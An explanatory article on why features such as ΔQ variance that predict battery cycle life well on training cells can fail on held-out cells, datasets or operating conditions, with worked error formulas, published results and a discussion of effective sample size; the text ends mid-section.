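# Why a feature that predicts well on training runs can fail on held-out runs

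## Features, trajectories and held-out runs

Lifetime prediction means using measurements from a working part, such as a battery, an engine or a bearing, to estimate how long it will last. Each part is called a unit, and its record from start to failure is its trajectory, or run. Models learn from the runs of units that have already failed. A model can fit those runs closely and still predict badly for units it has not seen.

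To build a model, engineers run a group of units to failure and record how long each one lasted. They use part of each trajectory to compute features, the numbers that the model takes as input. An engineer may design a feature by hand, such as the highest temperature in the first hundred cycles, or a neural network may derive it from the raw signals. The model maps the features x to an outcome y. A feature used as the only predictor is called a single-feature indicator. A health indicator is a feature meant to track how far a unit has degraded, such as a battery's capacity.

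Some models predict a unit's whole lifetime once, from early data. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025), for example, describes a model that needs at most the first 100 charge-discharge cycles. Other models predict remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of cycles left before failure, and update the prediction as the unit ages. Most batteries fade gradually, so battery researchers generally define failure as the cycle at which a cell can deliver only 80% of its nominal capacity.

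Each run yields one lifetime, which is known only when the cell fails. In *Predicting Battery Lifetime Under Varying Usage Conditions from Early Aging Data* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the longest-lasting of the 225 cells tested took 60.9 weeks to fail. *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (Severson, Attia and colleagues, 2019) reports about 96,700 cycles from 124 cells. Those cycles provide a lot of voltage and temperature data but only 124 examples of a lifetime. Many later studies reuse the data from these cells.

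### In-sample and held-out error

In-sample error is a model's error on the data that engineers used to fit it. Held-out error is its error on data that they kept apart from every step of fitting. Two measures of error are common in this field. With yᵢ for the observed life of unit i, ŷᵢ for the predicted life and n for the number of units, they are:

- root mean squared error, RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²], in cycles or hours;
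- mean absolute percentage error, MAPE = (100/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / yᵢ, in percent.

A prediction that is off by 100 cycles has a 50% error for a cell that lasts 200 cycles and a 5% error for a cell that lasts 2,000. Error in cycles and percentage error can therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Fitting includes any use of data to choose features, compare models or rescale the inputs, as well as to estimate the model's coefficients. *Joint Remaining Useful Life Prediction and Capacity Estimation of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) sets the preprocessing using only the training cells, chooses model settings on a separate validation set, and uses the test cells only at the end. If test cells influence any earlier choice, the model benefits from information it would not have in real use, which is called data leakage.

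Researchers hold data out at four levels, and the test usually gets harder from one level to the next. The lowest level is the single record. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026), a public battery benchmark, includes a "random" protocol that shuffles all cycles before dividing them into training and test data. Cycle 300 of a cell can then be in the training data and cycle 301 of the same cell in the test data. Zhu and colleagues call this protocol optimistic.

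Holding out whole units removes that overlap. *Joint Remaining Useful Life Prediction* keeps all data from one cell on the same side of the split. For one of its two datasets, it sets aside 22 cells for the final test and develops the model on 55 others. A held-out cell may still closely resemble cells in the training data. Li and colleagues cycled their cells in groups of four under identical conditions, so a random split by cell could easily put three cells from a group in training and the fourth in the test.

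An operating condition is a condition under which a unit is used, such as its charging rate, load, speed or temperature. To test a model on new conditions, researchers hold out every unit that ran under them. *Accurate battery lifetime prediction across diverse aging conditions with deep learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) arranges the battery cells of Severson and colleagues into two benchmarks that share a training set. MATR-1 tests a model on charging protocols that also appear in the training set, while MATR-2 tests it on protocols that do not.

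The highest level is the whole dataset, where the cell type, the laboratory and the measuring equipment may all be new. Bhattacharjee, Tushar and Saha (2026), in *NOCE-Net*, assembled about 700 batteries from ten public datasets and kept entire datasets out of training. On chemistries and usage patterns new to it, their network predicted battery voltage with a MAPE of 13.7%. (Voltage is an easier target to collect than lifetime, since every cycle supplies new values of it.)

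### How Severson and colleagues built ΔQ variance

The 124 cells were commercial cylindrical batteries of a single model, with a lithium iron phosphate cathode, a graphite anode and a nominal capacity of 1.1 ampere-hours (Ah). Severson and colleagues kept them at 30 °C and charged them with 72 different fast-charging protocols, which took 9 to 13.3 minutes to bring a cell from empty to 80% charge. They discharged every cell the same way, at a current that would drain the nominal capacity in 15 minutes. The cells lasted from about 150 to 2,300 cycles, with a mean of 806. K-Dense's *Predicting Lithium-Ion Battery Cycle Life from the First 100 Cycles* (2026), a reproduction from the released data, gives the exact range as 148 to 2,237.

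Early capacity turned out to be nearly useless as a predictor. At cycle 100, 81% of the cells could deliver slightly more charge than at the start. Capacity at cycle 2 had a correlation of −0.06 with the logarithm of cycle life, and capacity at cycle 100 a correlation of 0.27. Severson and colleagues looked instead at the shape of the discharge curve, and at how that shape changed between an early cycle and a later one. Their best single feature, ΔQ variance, takes five steps to compute and use:

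1. Take the discharge curves of cycles 10 and 100. Each curve gives Q(V), the charge that the cell has delivered by the time its voltage has fallen to V.
2. Fit a smooth function to each curve and evaluate it at 1,000 evenly spaced voltages between 3.5 and 2.0 volts, so that both curves have values at the same points.
3. Subtract one curve from the other at each voltage: ΔQ(V) = Q₁₀₀(V) − Q₁₀(V).
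4. Compute the variance of the 1,000 differences, (1/1000) Σ (ΔQ(Vₖ) − m)², where m is their mean.
5. Take the logarithm of the variance and fit a straight line from it to the logarithm of cycle life.

This variance is calculated across voltages within one cell, not across cells. If a cell delivered 0.01 Ah less at every voltage, its ΔQ variance would be zero. The variance is larger when the curve shifts a lot at some voltages and little at others. Severson and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how unevenly the change in dissipated energy is spread over the voltage range.

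Across all 124 cells, the logarithm of ΔQ variance had a correlation of −0.93 with the logarithm of cycle life (K-Dense recomputed it as −0.927), so a straight line accounts for 86% of the variation in log lifetime. Severson and colleagues also proposed a physical reason. When material in the negative electrode stops working, the voltages at which the electrode stores lithium shift, but the cell's capacity stays the same because the manufacturer made that electrode oversized. Once the loss uses up the spare material, metallic lithium begins to plate onto the electrode during charging, and capacity then falls quickly. The damage therefore affects the discharge curve long before it affects the capacity.

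They divided the cells into a training set of 41, a primary test set of 43 and a secondary test set of 40, and they generated the secondary set only after they had developed the models. Besides the one-feature model they fitted two larger ones with the elastic net, a form of linear regression that shrinks coefficients and drops many features altogether. The "discharge" model kept six features from the discharge data. The "full" model kept nine, among them charging time, temperature and internal resistance. Severson and colleagues report these errors:

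| Model | Training RMSE (cycles) | Primary test RMSE | Secondary test RMSE | Training MAPE | Primary test MAPE | Secondary test MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔQ variance only | 103 | 138 | 196 | 14.1% | 14.7% | 11.4% |
| Discharge, 6 features | 76 | 91 | 173 | 9.8% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Full, 9 features | 51 | 118 | 214 | 5.6% | 14.1% | 10.7% |

Predicting the average training life for every cell gives an error of about 30% on the primary set and 36% on the secondary set. ΔQ variance alone does far better, even on the secondary set, whose data Severson and colleagues generated after developing the model.

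The extra features are harder to judge. They halve the in-sample RMSE, from 103 cycles to 51, but on the secondary set the full model has a higher RMSE than the one-feature model (214 cycles against 196) and a slightly lower MAPE. The primary-set percentages also depend heavily on one unusual cell that failed very early. Excluding it lowers the full model's MAPE from 14.1% to 7.5%. Each set has only about forty cells, so a single battery can change the conclusion.

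### Three ways for a population to differ

Statisticians describe a population of units by the joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of feature value and outcome. The population that supplied the training data is the source domain, and the population on which someone uses the model is the target domain. Any difference between their joint distributions is a distribution shift. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

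p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y),

and the main types of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Severson and colleagues found that faster charging shifted the discharge curves more, so a model fitted to slowly charged cells would have to make predictions from larger values of ΔQ variance when applied to quickly charged ones. If a given ΔQ variance still corresponded to the same lifetime, this would be pure covariate shift. A model that had captured the true relation would still predict well, but a straight line fitted over a narrow range might not, since the true relation could curve outside that range.

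Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so the same feature value goes with a different lifetime. Li and colleagues found two nickel-manganese-cobalt cells, from groups used in different ways, that had similar ΔQ variance but very different lifetimes. When two populations differ in this way, a line fitted to one is wrong for the other, and more data from the first cannot correct it.

Label shift is a change in the mix of outcomes, p(y), while p(x | y) stays the same, so cells with a given lifetime look the same as before. The 124 cells come close to an example, with a median life of 580 cycles in the primary test set and 964.5 in the secondary one (Attia, Severson and Witmer, 2021, *Statistical learning for accurate and interpretable battery lifetime prediction*).

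A change in the mix of short-lived and long-lived cells can mislead a model even if cells age in the same way as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of short-lived cells and 20% of long-lived cells have a high ΔQ variance. If half of all cells are short-lived, a cell with a high value has an 80% chance of being short-lived. If only a tenth are short-lived, the chance is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Label shift therefore changes p(y | x) too, and it can be hard to distinguish from a change in the ageing process using the features and lifetimes of a few dozen cells.

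Real populations usually differ in more than one factor. The secondary test cells went through new charging protocols, and they began cycling nearly a year after the others. According to Attia and colleagues, they lost about 0.01 Ah to ageing in that time. This is 1% of nominal capacity, but about 5% of the 0.22 Ah that a cell loses before it reaches the end of its life. The ΔQ curves of these cells also had small positive values near 3.25 volts, which may be another sign that the batches differ.

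Attia and colleagues found a feature that did much worse on this later batch. They replaced the variance of the ΔQ values with the distance between two of their percentiles and tried the possible pairs in steps of one percentile. This gave several thousand candidate features for 41 training cells. The distance from the 31st to the 62nd percentile fitted the training cells best. Its RMSE was 82 cycles on the training set, 109 on the primary test set and 261 on the secondary test set. The interquartile range (25th to 75th percentile) had a higher RMSE on the training set, 99 cycles, but a lower one on the secondary test set, 190 cycles.

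Attia and colleagues suggest overfitting, and their plots show a more specific possible cause. The 31st and 62nd percentiles both fell on a sharp shoulder of the ΔQ curve near 3.2 volts in almost all the training and primary test cells, but generally missed it in the secondary cells. Using a wider distance, from the 1st to the 75th percentile, would have reduced the secondary error to 169 cycles, but the training error gave no reason to choose it. The primary test set didn't reveal the problem either, because its cells came from the same two batches as the training cells.

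The search tested thousands of candidate features on few cells, the later batch differed from the earlier ones, and the winning feature depended on where a shoulder happened to lie. Any of these could explain part of the 261 cycles. Which properties of a feature, the data or the search cause a feature that fits one set of units closely to fail on another?

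## When a feature's relation to the outcome changes between populations

The simplest lifetime model is a straight line in one feature. If the relation between feature and outcome changes, a short calculation gives the error of the old line on the new units. Suppose engineers fit the line ŷ = a + bx to the training units, while units in the new population follow

y = a′ + b′x + ε,

where the noise ε has a mean of zero and a variance of s² at every value of x. In a battery model, x would be the logarithm of ΔQ variance and y the logarithm of cycle life. The error for one unit is

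ŷ − y = (a − a′) + (b − b′)x − ε.

Let m and v be the mean and variance of the feature in the new population. Replacing x by m + (x − m), squaring and averaging gives

expected squared error = s² + [(a − a′) + (b − b′)m]² + (b − b′)²v.

The cross terms vanish because x − m averages zero over the population and ε averages zero at every x.

No line could remove s². The bracket, before squaring, is the gap between the average prediction and the average outcome, and the last term is the error from a slope that is too steep or too shallow. If both populations follow the same line, only s² remains, wherever the new feature values lie. If the slopes differ, the error grows quickly as a unit's feature value gets farther from the point where the two lines cross.

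A constant error on a logarithmic scale is a constant percentage error in lifetime. A prediction that is 0.2 too high in natural logarithms is e^0.2, or about 1.22, times the actual lifetime, which is an overestimate of 22%.

### A strong correlation can go with useless predictions

Take a = a′ = 0, b = −1, b′ = −0.5 and s² = 0.1. In training, let the feature have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The outcome then has a variance of 1.1, of which noise makes up 0.1, so R² is 1 − 0.1/1.1 = 0.91. In the new population, let the feature have a mean of 2 and the same variance of 1. The expected squared error of the training line is

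0.1 + (−0.5 × 2)² + (−0.5)² × 1 = 1.35.

The outcome's variance in the new population is only 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, so R² is 1 − 1.35/0.35, or about −2.9. The predictions have almost four times the squared error of guessing that population's mean for every unit. The correlation between feature and outcome is −0.5/√0.35, or about −0.85, against −0.95 in training, so a researcher who checked only the correlation would probably conclude that the feature still works.

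Correlation does not change when someone adds a constant to every prediction or multiplies every prediction by the same positive number. It therefore cannot reveal a wrong intercept or a slope of the wrong size. A correlation that survives in a new population shows that a line could predict well there, but not that the old line does. Three lines with the same correlation give very different results:

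| Line applied to the new population | Expected squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Training line | 1.35 | −2.9 |
| Training slope, with the average prediction corrected | 0.35 | 0 |
| Line refitted to the new population | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Correcting the line's average prediction removes most of the error, but the line still does no better than guessing the mean because its slope is twice the true slope. In general, a line with the right average beats guessing the mean only if its slope has the same sign as the true slope and is less than twice as steep.

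A table in *Feature Engineering for Machine Learning Enabled Early Prediction of Battery Lifetime* appears to contain a real case. Paulson, Kubal and colleagues built models from 300 pouch cells with six cathode materials, leaving out one material at a time and testing on it. For the cathode NMC622, a form of nickel-manganese-cobalt oxide, an ensemble of randomised decision trees had an RMSE of 182 cycles and an R² of 0.945. A support vector model had a lower RMSE, 135 cycles, but also a lower R², 0.821. A model can't have both a lower RMSE and a lower R² on the same cells if R² means one minus squared error over variance, so the reported values are presumably squared correlations. If so, the trees' predictions correlated more strongly with the observed lifetimes but had a larger typical error.

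Negative R² also occurs in practice. *HyBattNet* (2025) reports that a model trained on one battery dataset and tested on another without adaptation had a high RMSE and a negative R².

A correlation can also weaken without the predictions getting worse. Suppose the new population follows the training line with the same noise, but its feature values have a variance of only 0.04. The expected squared error stays at 0.1, but the correlation weakens from −0.95 to −0.53 because the feature varies less while the noise is unchanged. Correlations are therefore hard to compare between datasets whose feature values have different spreads.

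### The original line on other datasets

In 2022 four employees of Voltaiq, which runs an online platform for battery data, published *An open access tool for exploring machine learning model choice* in *Frontiers in Energy Research*. They rebuilt Severson and colleagues' one-feature and "discharge" models, trained them on the original training cells, and applied them without refitting to public datasets that covered other cathode materials and charging rates from very fast to slow.

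Voltaiq has an interest in the article's conclusion that battery researchers need larger and more varied datasets, because the article presents the company's platform as a place to find and share them. The four employees who wrote it disclose that they work for Voltaiq, and they released their script so that others can repeat the analysis. They compared cycles 20 and 99 instead of 10 and 100 so that they could compute the features for every dataset. They also set the end of life at 85% of the capacity at cycle 20.

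On the secondary test set from the original data, the one-feature model had a mean absolute percentage error of 12.6%. On the unseen datasets, its error averaged 22% and ranged from 17%, for a dataset of only seven cells, to 30%. Many of the new cells had ΔQ variances outside the range of the training cells. Within individual datasets, predicted lifetimes rose too steeply or too slowly as observed lifetimes increased. Either a poor fit outside the training range or a changed slope could produce this pattern.

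The discharge model did far worse, predicting physically impossible lifetimes for many of the unseen cells. With several features, the bracket in the error formula becomes (a − a′) + Σ(bⱼ − bⱼ′)mⱼ, so each feature adds another coefficient that can be wrong and another mean that can change.

The Voltaiq team found that the datasets differed most in the intercept of a line fitted to capacity between cycles 22 and 99, one of the model's three most heavily weighted features. This intercept is roughly the cell's early capacity, so the differences may be partly due to cell size. According to *BatteryML*, an open-source platform for comparing battery models (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2023), the training cells all had a nominal capacity of 1.1 Ah, whereas two of the unseen datasets contain cells of 2.8 and 3.4 Ah.

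A linear model can predict an absurd lifetime when a feature's value is far from its training mean. Suppose the value is 50 training standard deviations above the mean and the coefficient is 0.1 per standard deviation. The predicted log lifetime then rises by 5, which multiplies the predicted lifetime by e⁵, or about 150. ΔQ variance can cause the same problem, since a cell twice the size that ages in the same way has four times the ΔQ variance. But a model that uses only this feature has just one slope that can be wrong.

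The single feature thus transferred better than a larger set that included it, even though the larger set had predicted held-out cells from the original experiment more accurately.

### Training on a mixture

The Voltaiq team next pooled all the datasets, trained on 60% of the cells and tested on the rest. The error fell to about 23% or less on every dataset (the article's introduction gives 25%). The one-feature model improved only slightly, while the discharge model improved greatly. The discharge model's weight on ΔQ variance rose and its other weights shrank by a factor of about ten, making it almost a one-feature model too. The predictions for individual datasets still had the wrong slope.

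In the worked example, if half the training units come from the original population and half from the new one, the best single line is ŷ = 0.125 − 0.625x. Its expected squared error is 0.13 in the new population, down from 1.35, but 0.26 in the original one, up from 0.10. Pooling protects against very large errors, but the resulting line is somewhat wrong for both populations.

Pooling also makes the test easier, because every dataset in the Voltaiq test had contributed training cells. The 23% is the error on held-out cells from those datasets, not on held-out datasets.

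Paulson and colleagues found that more varied training data helped them predict the lifetimes of cells with wholly unseen chemistries. When they tested on cells with one NMC cathode, errors were considerably higher after training only on cells with other NMC cathodes than when the training data also included two quite different cathode materials. For the support vector model, every mean absolute error was more than 100 cycles higher. They found this somewhat unexpected and suggested that the materials may share useful features. Even with the extra data, predictions were still worse for unseen chemistries. The tree model's mean absolute error was 78 cycles when the training set included cells of the same chemistry and 230 when it did not.

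### When refitting does not help

Refitting the line to the new population sets a to a′ and b to b′, so the only remaining error is s². If the error is still large after refitting, the feature predicts lifetime poorly in that population, whatever the coefficients.

The Voltaiq team calculated the correlation between ΔQ variance and lifetime separately for each dataset. The weakest values were −0.74 for cells with a nickel-cobalt-aluminium cathode, −0.58 for cells that blend NMC with lithium cobalt oxide, and −0.42 for a set of NMC cells. Squaring these values shows that a straight line accounts for 55%, 34% and 18% of the variation in lifetime, respectively.

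The −0.58 may be weak evidence about the feature. *BatteryML* lists 14 cells in that dataset, with a mean life of 248 cycles and a standard deviation of only 15. A guess of the mean would usually be within a few percent, so there is little variation for any feature to predict. When the Voltaiq team refitted their models to these cells, the predictions were barely more accurate than that guess.

The correlation of −0.42 is more puzzling because ΔQ variance predicted lifetime very well for another set of NMC cells from the same laboratory, and the main form of ageing in both sets seems to have been loss of usable lithium. One difference is that the researchers had varied the formation protocol (the first charges and discharges after assembly, which build a protective film on the negative electrode) for the set with the weak correlation. Both sets are also small, so chance may account for part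 of the difference in correlation.

Larger comparisons are available from a benchmark that several groups now use. Eivazi, Sharaawy and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBatt*, compare a new neural network with older models, and their results include the one-feature and discharge models of Severson and colleagues. Each dataset has its own training and test cells, so these are refitted models:

| Benchmark | RMSE, guessing the training mean (cycles) | RMSE, ΔQ variance only | RMSE, discharge model | MAPE, guessing the mean | MAPE, ΔQ variance only |
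|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATR-1 | 399 | 138 | 86 | 28% | 15% |
| MATR-2 | 511 | 196 | 173 | 36% | 12% |
| HUST | 420 | 398 | 322 | 18% | 17% |
| MIX-100 | 573 | 521 | 1,743 | 59% | 39% |
| MIX-20 | 593 | 601 | over 2,000 | 102% | 95% |

The two MATR rows are for the original test sets. MIX-100 combines public datasets with different cathode materials, cell shapes and temperatures. MIX-20 uses only the first 20 cycles to predict when a cell will fall to 90% of its capacity.

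HUST is the most instructive row because its cells have the same chemistry, nominal capacity and manufacturer as the original ones. According to *HybridoNet-Adapt* (2025), all 77 cells went through the same fast-charging protocol at 30 °C, but each had its own multi-stage discharge protocol. Severson and colleagues had varied the charging protocol instead. Compared with guessing the mean, using ΔQ variance reduces squared error by 88% for MATR-1 but by only 10% for HUST.

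One possible reason is that a cell's voltage depends on the current, so the shape of its discharge curve depends on the discharge protocol as well as on ageing. The same amount of ageing may therefore produce different ΔQ variances in two HUST cells. Another possibility is that the relation stayed much the same while the range of lifetimes narrowed. ΔQ variance has an error of 17% on HUST, only slightly worse than the 15% on MATR-1. But the HUST lifetimes have a standard deviation of about 20% of their mean, against 45% for the full MATR collection, so an error of this size is much less useful there. Applying the original line to HUST without refitting would help to distinguish the two explanations.

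Early HUST data contain more information than ΔQ variance captures. Eivazi and colleagues' network used the discharge curves of the first 100 cycles and reached an error of 9% on the same test cells.

On the mixed benchmarks, refitting one line for all kinds of cell gives modest gains at best, and the discharge model does much worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues, who defined these benchmarks, concluded that features designed around lithium iron phosphate cells may not carry over to diverse ageing conditions. The developers of pretrained battery models give a similar reason for learning features from raw data.

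In *BatteryML*, ΔQ variance halves the error on a combination of four datasets, from 239 cycles to 118, but perhaps only because it separates short-lived datasets from long-lived ones. The datasets' mean lifetimes are 209, 248, 566 and 658 cycles. A feature that only distinguished the first two from the last two would predict well on the combination, even if it could not rank the cells within any dataset.

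### Several ageing processes behind one number

The dataset of Li and colleagues shows why the relation can weaken. It covers 225 small commercial pouch cells with an NMC cathode, cycled at different charging rates, discharging rates and depths of discharge. Depth of discharge is the share of a cell's capacity used in each cycle, and it ranged from 4% to 100%. Cycles that don't fully discharge a cell give no complete discharge curve, so Li and colleagues interrupted the cycling every week for two slow, full cycles. They calculated ΔQ from the full cycles at weeks 0 and 3.

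Across all 225 cells, ΔQ variance had a correlation of −0.686 with lifetime, so a straight line accounts for 47% of the variation in lifetime. For the original fast-charged cells, a straight line on logarithmic scales accounts for 86%.

The two cells with similar ΔQ variance but very different lifetimes help explain the drop. Their ΔQ curves had different shapes, with changes at different voltages, and one cell had lost noticeably more capacity by the end of the discharge. Variance discards this information because it depends on how widely the 1,000 differences scatter, not on the voltage each belongs to.

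Where the curve changes matters because different kinds of damage affect different parts of it. A cell can lose lithium to side reactions, and either electrode can lose active material, which is the material that stores lithium. According to Li and colleagues, the narrow range of conditions in the original dataset made its cells age mainly by losing active material at the negative electrode. Li and colleagues' own cells aged through several processes, in proportions that varied with use.

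An invented model shows how such a mixture changes both the slope and the noise. Let L and M be the amounts of two kinds of damage in a cell's early life. Suppose the feature measures their sum, x = L + M, but the second kind shortens life only half as much, so that y = −L − 0.5M. The slope of y on x is −1 if cells differ only in L and −0.5 if they differ only in M. These are the two slopes of the worked example, and they differ because the source of the variation between cells has changed, while each kind of damage still has the same effect on lifetime.

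If L and M vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the best slope is −0.75. That line still leaves an extra error variance of 0.125, because cells with the same sum can have different lifetimes. Reducing this error would require a feature that separates L from M, not more cells.

Li and colleagues looked for a more specific feature of this kind. They used incremental capacity, dQ/dV, which is the charge a cell delivers per volt of voltage change, and searched for the voltage window in which its early change tracked lifetime best. The best window was 3.60 to 3.90 volts, where the mean change had a correlation of −0.848 with lifetime. They think this change probably reflects the loss of active material. The search covered 3.0 to 4.2 volts in steps of 0.01 volts, which allows about 7,000 windows, so some of the feature's advantage over ΔQ variance may be luck. The physical interpretation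 and the larger number of cells make this feature more credible than one selected using 41 cells.

A relation can even change sign between populations. Paulson and colleagues measured how a cell's average discharge voltage changed over the first 100 cycles. In cells with a high-voltage spinel cathode, this change correlated positively with lifetime. The correlation was negative in cells with a lithium- and manganese-rich cathode, whose voltage is known to fade with use, and absent in NMC cells. A line fitted to the spinel cells would rank the lifetimes of the manganese-rich cells in the wrong order, and pooling the two groups could cancel the relation.

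A feature can lose predictive value even when the battery chemistry stays the same. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025) examined 28 physics-based features in 123 cells and found that their importance for predicting cycle life varied with temperature and the charging and discharging rates.

### A third feature that helped on familiar cells

If one number cannot distinguish several processes, an obvious remedy is to add features. Li and colleagues tested this by training on 116 cells with a depth of discharge above roughly 40%. They then tested on 60 other cells from the same range and, separately, on the remaining 49 cells, which had shallower discharges. These 49 generally lived longer than the training cells, none of which lasted more than 36.6 weeks.

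Their two-feature model used the incremental-capacity feature and the change in the time that a cell spends at constant voltage near the end of charging. The three-feature model added depth of discharge itself. The results, with three simpler models for comparison, were:

| Model | Training MAPE | Deep-discharge test MAPE | Shallow-discharge test MAPE | Shallow-discharge test RMSE (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
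| Guessing the training mean | 35.0% | 31.5% | 47.5% | 18.5 |
| Charging rate, discharging rate and depth only | 24.8% | 19.0% | 23.7% | 9.8 |
| Discharge model, 5 features | 23.9% | 28.0% | 24.8% | 11.5 |
| Two features | 17.3% | 16.0% | 24.4% | 7.8 |
| Three features | 16.5% | 15.1% | 33.0% | 9.7 |

The third feature lowered the error on the deep-discharge test cells from 16.0% to 15.1% and raised it on the shallow-discharge cells from 24.4% to 33.0%. The reduction is much smaller than the increase and could be chance in a set of 60 cells, many of which shared their operating conditions.

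Li and colleagues call this overfitting, but the deep-discharge results suggest a somewhat different problem. If the third coefficient had mainly fitted noise in the training cells, the error on other cells from the same range should have risen too. More likely, the coefficient described the effect of depth reasonably well in the range where they had data, but gave bad predictions when extended to depths as low as 4%. A test set drawn from the training range cannot reveal this. In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training set, the third feature lowered the average error but made it vary more from run to run. A hierarchical version of the model, which fits related lines for groups of cells, also got worse with the third feature, but by less.

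The discharge model, built around ΔQ variance and related measures of early ageing, had a higher MAPE on both test sets than a model that used only the settings engineers chose for the cycling equipment. On the deep-discharge cells, the discharge model's MAPE was 28.0%, compared with 19.0% for the settings model. The discharge model still predicted better than guessing the mean.

### How the discharge limits the feature

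The relation can survive a change of chemistry and operating conditions. Sulzer, Mohtat and colleagues (2020), in *Promise and Challenges of a Data-Driven Approach for Battery Lifetime Prognostics*, cycled 12 NMC cells at −5, 25 and 45 °C, with four combinations of charging and discharging rates. They measured life by the total charge passed through the cell, in ampere-hours (Ah), and calculated ΔQ between the points at which 10 and 190 Ah had passed. ΔQ variance had a correlation of −0.90 with lifetime on logarithmic scales, even though the discharge curves came from ordinary cycling at these temperatures and rates. The capacity remaining after 200 Ah had a correlation of only 0.50.

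They also had some evidence for why the relation held. Slow diagnostic tests during the experiment let them estimate how much lithium and active material each cell had lost. ΔQ variance rose with lithium loss in the same way at every temperature and rate. In terms of the invented model above, the cells seem to have differed mainly in one kind of damage.

But twelve cells are too few to estimate the strength of the relation precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.90 in 12 cells runs from about −0.67 to −0.97, which includes the −0.686 that Li and colleagues found in 225 cells. Sulzer and colleagues also chose 10 and 190 Ah because this pair gave the best correlation. The strong NMC result in the Voltaiq study comes from the same cells, so the two findings are not independent evidence.

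When they left out the end of the discharge, the correlation weakened rapidly. A cell's voltage drops steeply over the last tenth of a full discharge, and much of the useful difference between early and later curves is in that drop. The correlation fell further when they also left out the part around 40% depth of discharge, where the slope of the voltage curve peaks. Sulzer and colleagues expected a similar problem for the original lithium iron phosphate cells, whose voltage curves become informative only at about 90% depth, so a driver who recharges with 30% of the charge left would never record the informative part.

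Charging is easier to control than driving, so they tried the charging curve instead. The variance of its ΔQ had a correlation of only −0.57 with lifetime (−0.53 in a figure caption). One possible reason they give is that an aged cell's voltage jumps at the start of charging, so the lowest part of the curve is missing.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher test in *Chemistry-aware battery degradation prediction under simulated real-world cyclic protocols*. They converted a standard highway driving schedule into the power an electric car would draw, then used a statistical model of that power profile to generate a new random discharge for every cycle. The power changed about 34 times per discharge, and the tests covered seven temperatures from −10 to 70 °C. Of 151 cells, they used the 95 that completed at least 50 cycles before falling to 80% of nominal capacity. The ΔQ method, adapted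 to these data, had a MAPE of 75%.

A feature may predict poorly in a new population partly because it measures ageing with more noise there. When two discharges follow different power profiles, the difference between their curves reflects the profiles as well as ageing. Suppose the ageing part of the feature has variance v and the profiles add an unrelated disturbance with variance u. The slope of lifetime on the measured feature then shrinks from b to bv/(v + u). If u equals v, the slope halves and the variance of lifetime around the refitted line rises by b²v/2. Refitting can correct the slope but cannot remove this added variance.

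The random discharges may account for only part of the 75%, because the cells also differed in temperature. Percentage errors can also be very large for short-lived cells, and the comparison appeared in a paper proposing a rival method. That method used up to 112,900 automatically generated features, a very large number for 95 cells.

Health indicators in actual vehicles can be just as sensitive to measurement conditions. *Battery health reporting fails independent validation across manufacturers* (2026) compared the battery health that vehicles report with measured capacity. For one electric-vehicle platform, the rank correlation was 0.62 in a filtered sample of 19 and −0.18 in the unfiltered sample of 63. The second correlation is too weak to distinguish from no relation.

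## Many measurements from few units

Each run yields only one lifetime, so researchers often cut runs into windows, such as single battery cycles or one-second pieces of a vibration recording, and label each window as a training example. Six bearings with 1,000 windows each give 6,000 labelled examples but only six lifetimes. The windows from one bearing come from the same piece of metal in the same housing, so each new window adds little new information.

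The labels within a run are redundant too. A cell that lasts L cycles has L − t cycles left at cycle t, so L determines every remaining-useful-life label in the run.

### Effective sample size

Suppose that a quantity has variance σ² in every window, that any two windows from the same unit have a correlation of ρ, and that windows from different units are independent. The mean of k windows from one unit then has a variance of

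σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k.

Averaging over several units divides this by the number of units. With N windows in all, the overall mean has a variance of σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/N, while the mean of n independent observations has a variance of σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

This n is the effective sample size. For six units with 1,000 windows each and ρ = 0.9, it is 6,000/900.1, or about 6.7. It is slightly above six because averaging reduces the noise that differs between windows of the same unit. Ten windows per unit would already give 6.6, and adding more windows could never raise it above 6/0.9, or about 6.67. Two more units with 1,000 windows each would raise it to 8.9. Even with ρ as low as 0.1, the 6,000 windows are equivalent to only about 59 independent ones.

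The formula treats all pairs of windows within a unit as equally correlated, but neighbouring windows usually resemble each other more than distant ones. It also applies to an average. For the slope of a regression line, ρ is replaced by the product of two within-unit correlations, one for the feature and one for the model's errors. If these are 0.5 and 0.9, the 6,000 windows give about as much information about the slope as 13 independent windows.

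Researchers can estimate ρ from repeated measurements. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) did this for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They divided the variance of each feature into stable differences between people, differences between recording sessions, and a remainder. The share due to stable differences between people is the intraclass correlation, an estimate of ρ. Over four sessions spanning 199 days, differences between people accounted for substantially more of the variance than drift between sessions.

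Test data, like training data, can contain far fewer independent measurements than their number suggests. *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises* (2026) describes prediction intervals for battery state of health (the capacity a cell has left as a share of its nominal capacity) that were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. On Severson and colleagues' 83 test cells, they did so 87.5% of the time overall, but for one cell they did so on only 1.4% of 148 cycles. (This is apparently the same early failure that distorted the percentage errors on the primary test set.) If the cycles had been independent draws, the coverage for a single cell would almost always have been between 82% and 98%. But an interval that misses the true value at one cycle tends to miss it at the same cell's next cycle too.

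### Recognising the unit instead of its condition

A random split of the windows puts most units in both the training set and the test set, so a flexible model can learn to identify each unit and match it to its label. It will then score well on the test windows even if it has learned nothing that applies to other units.

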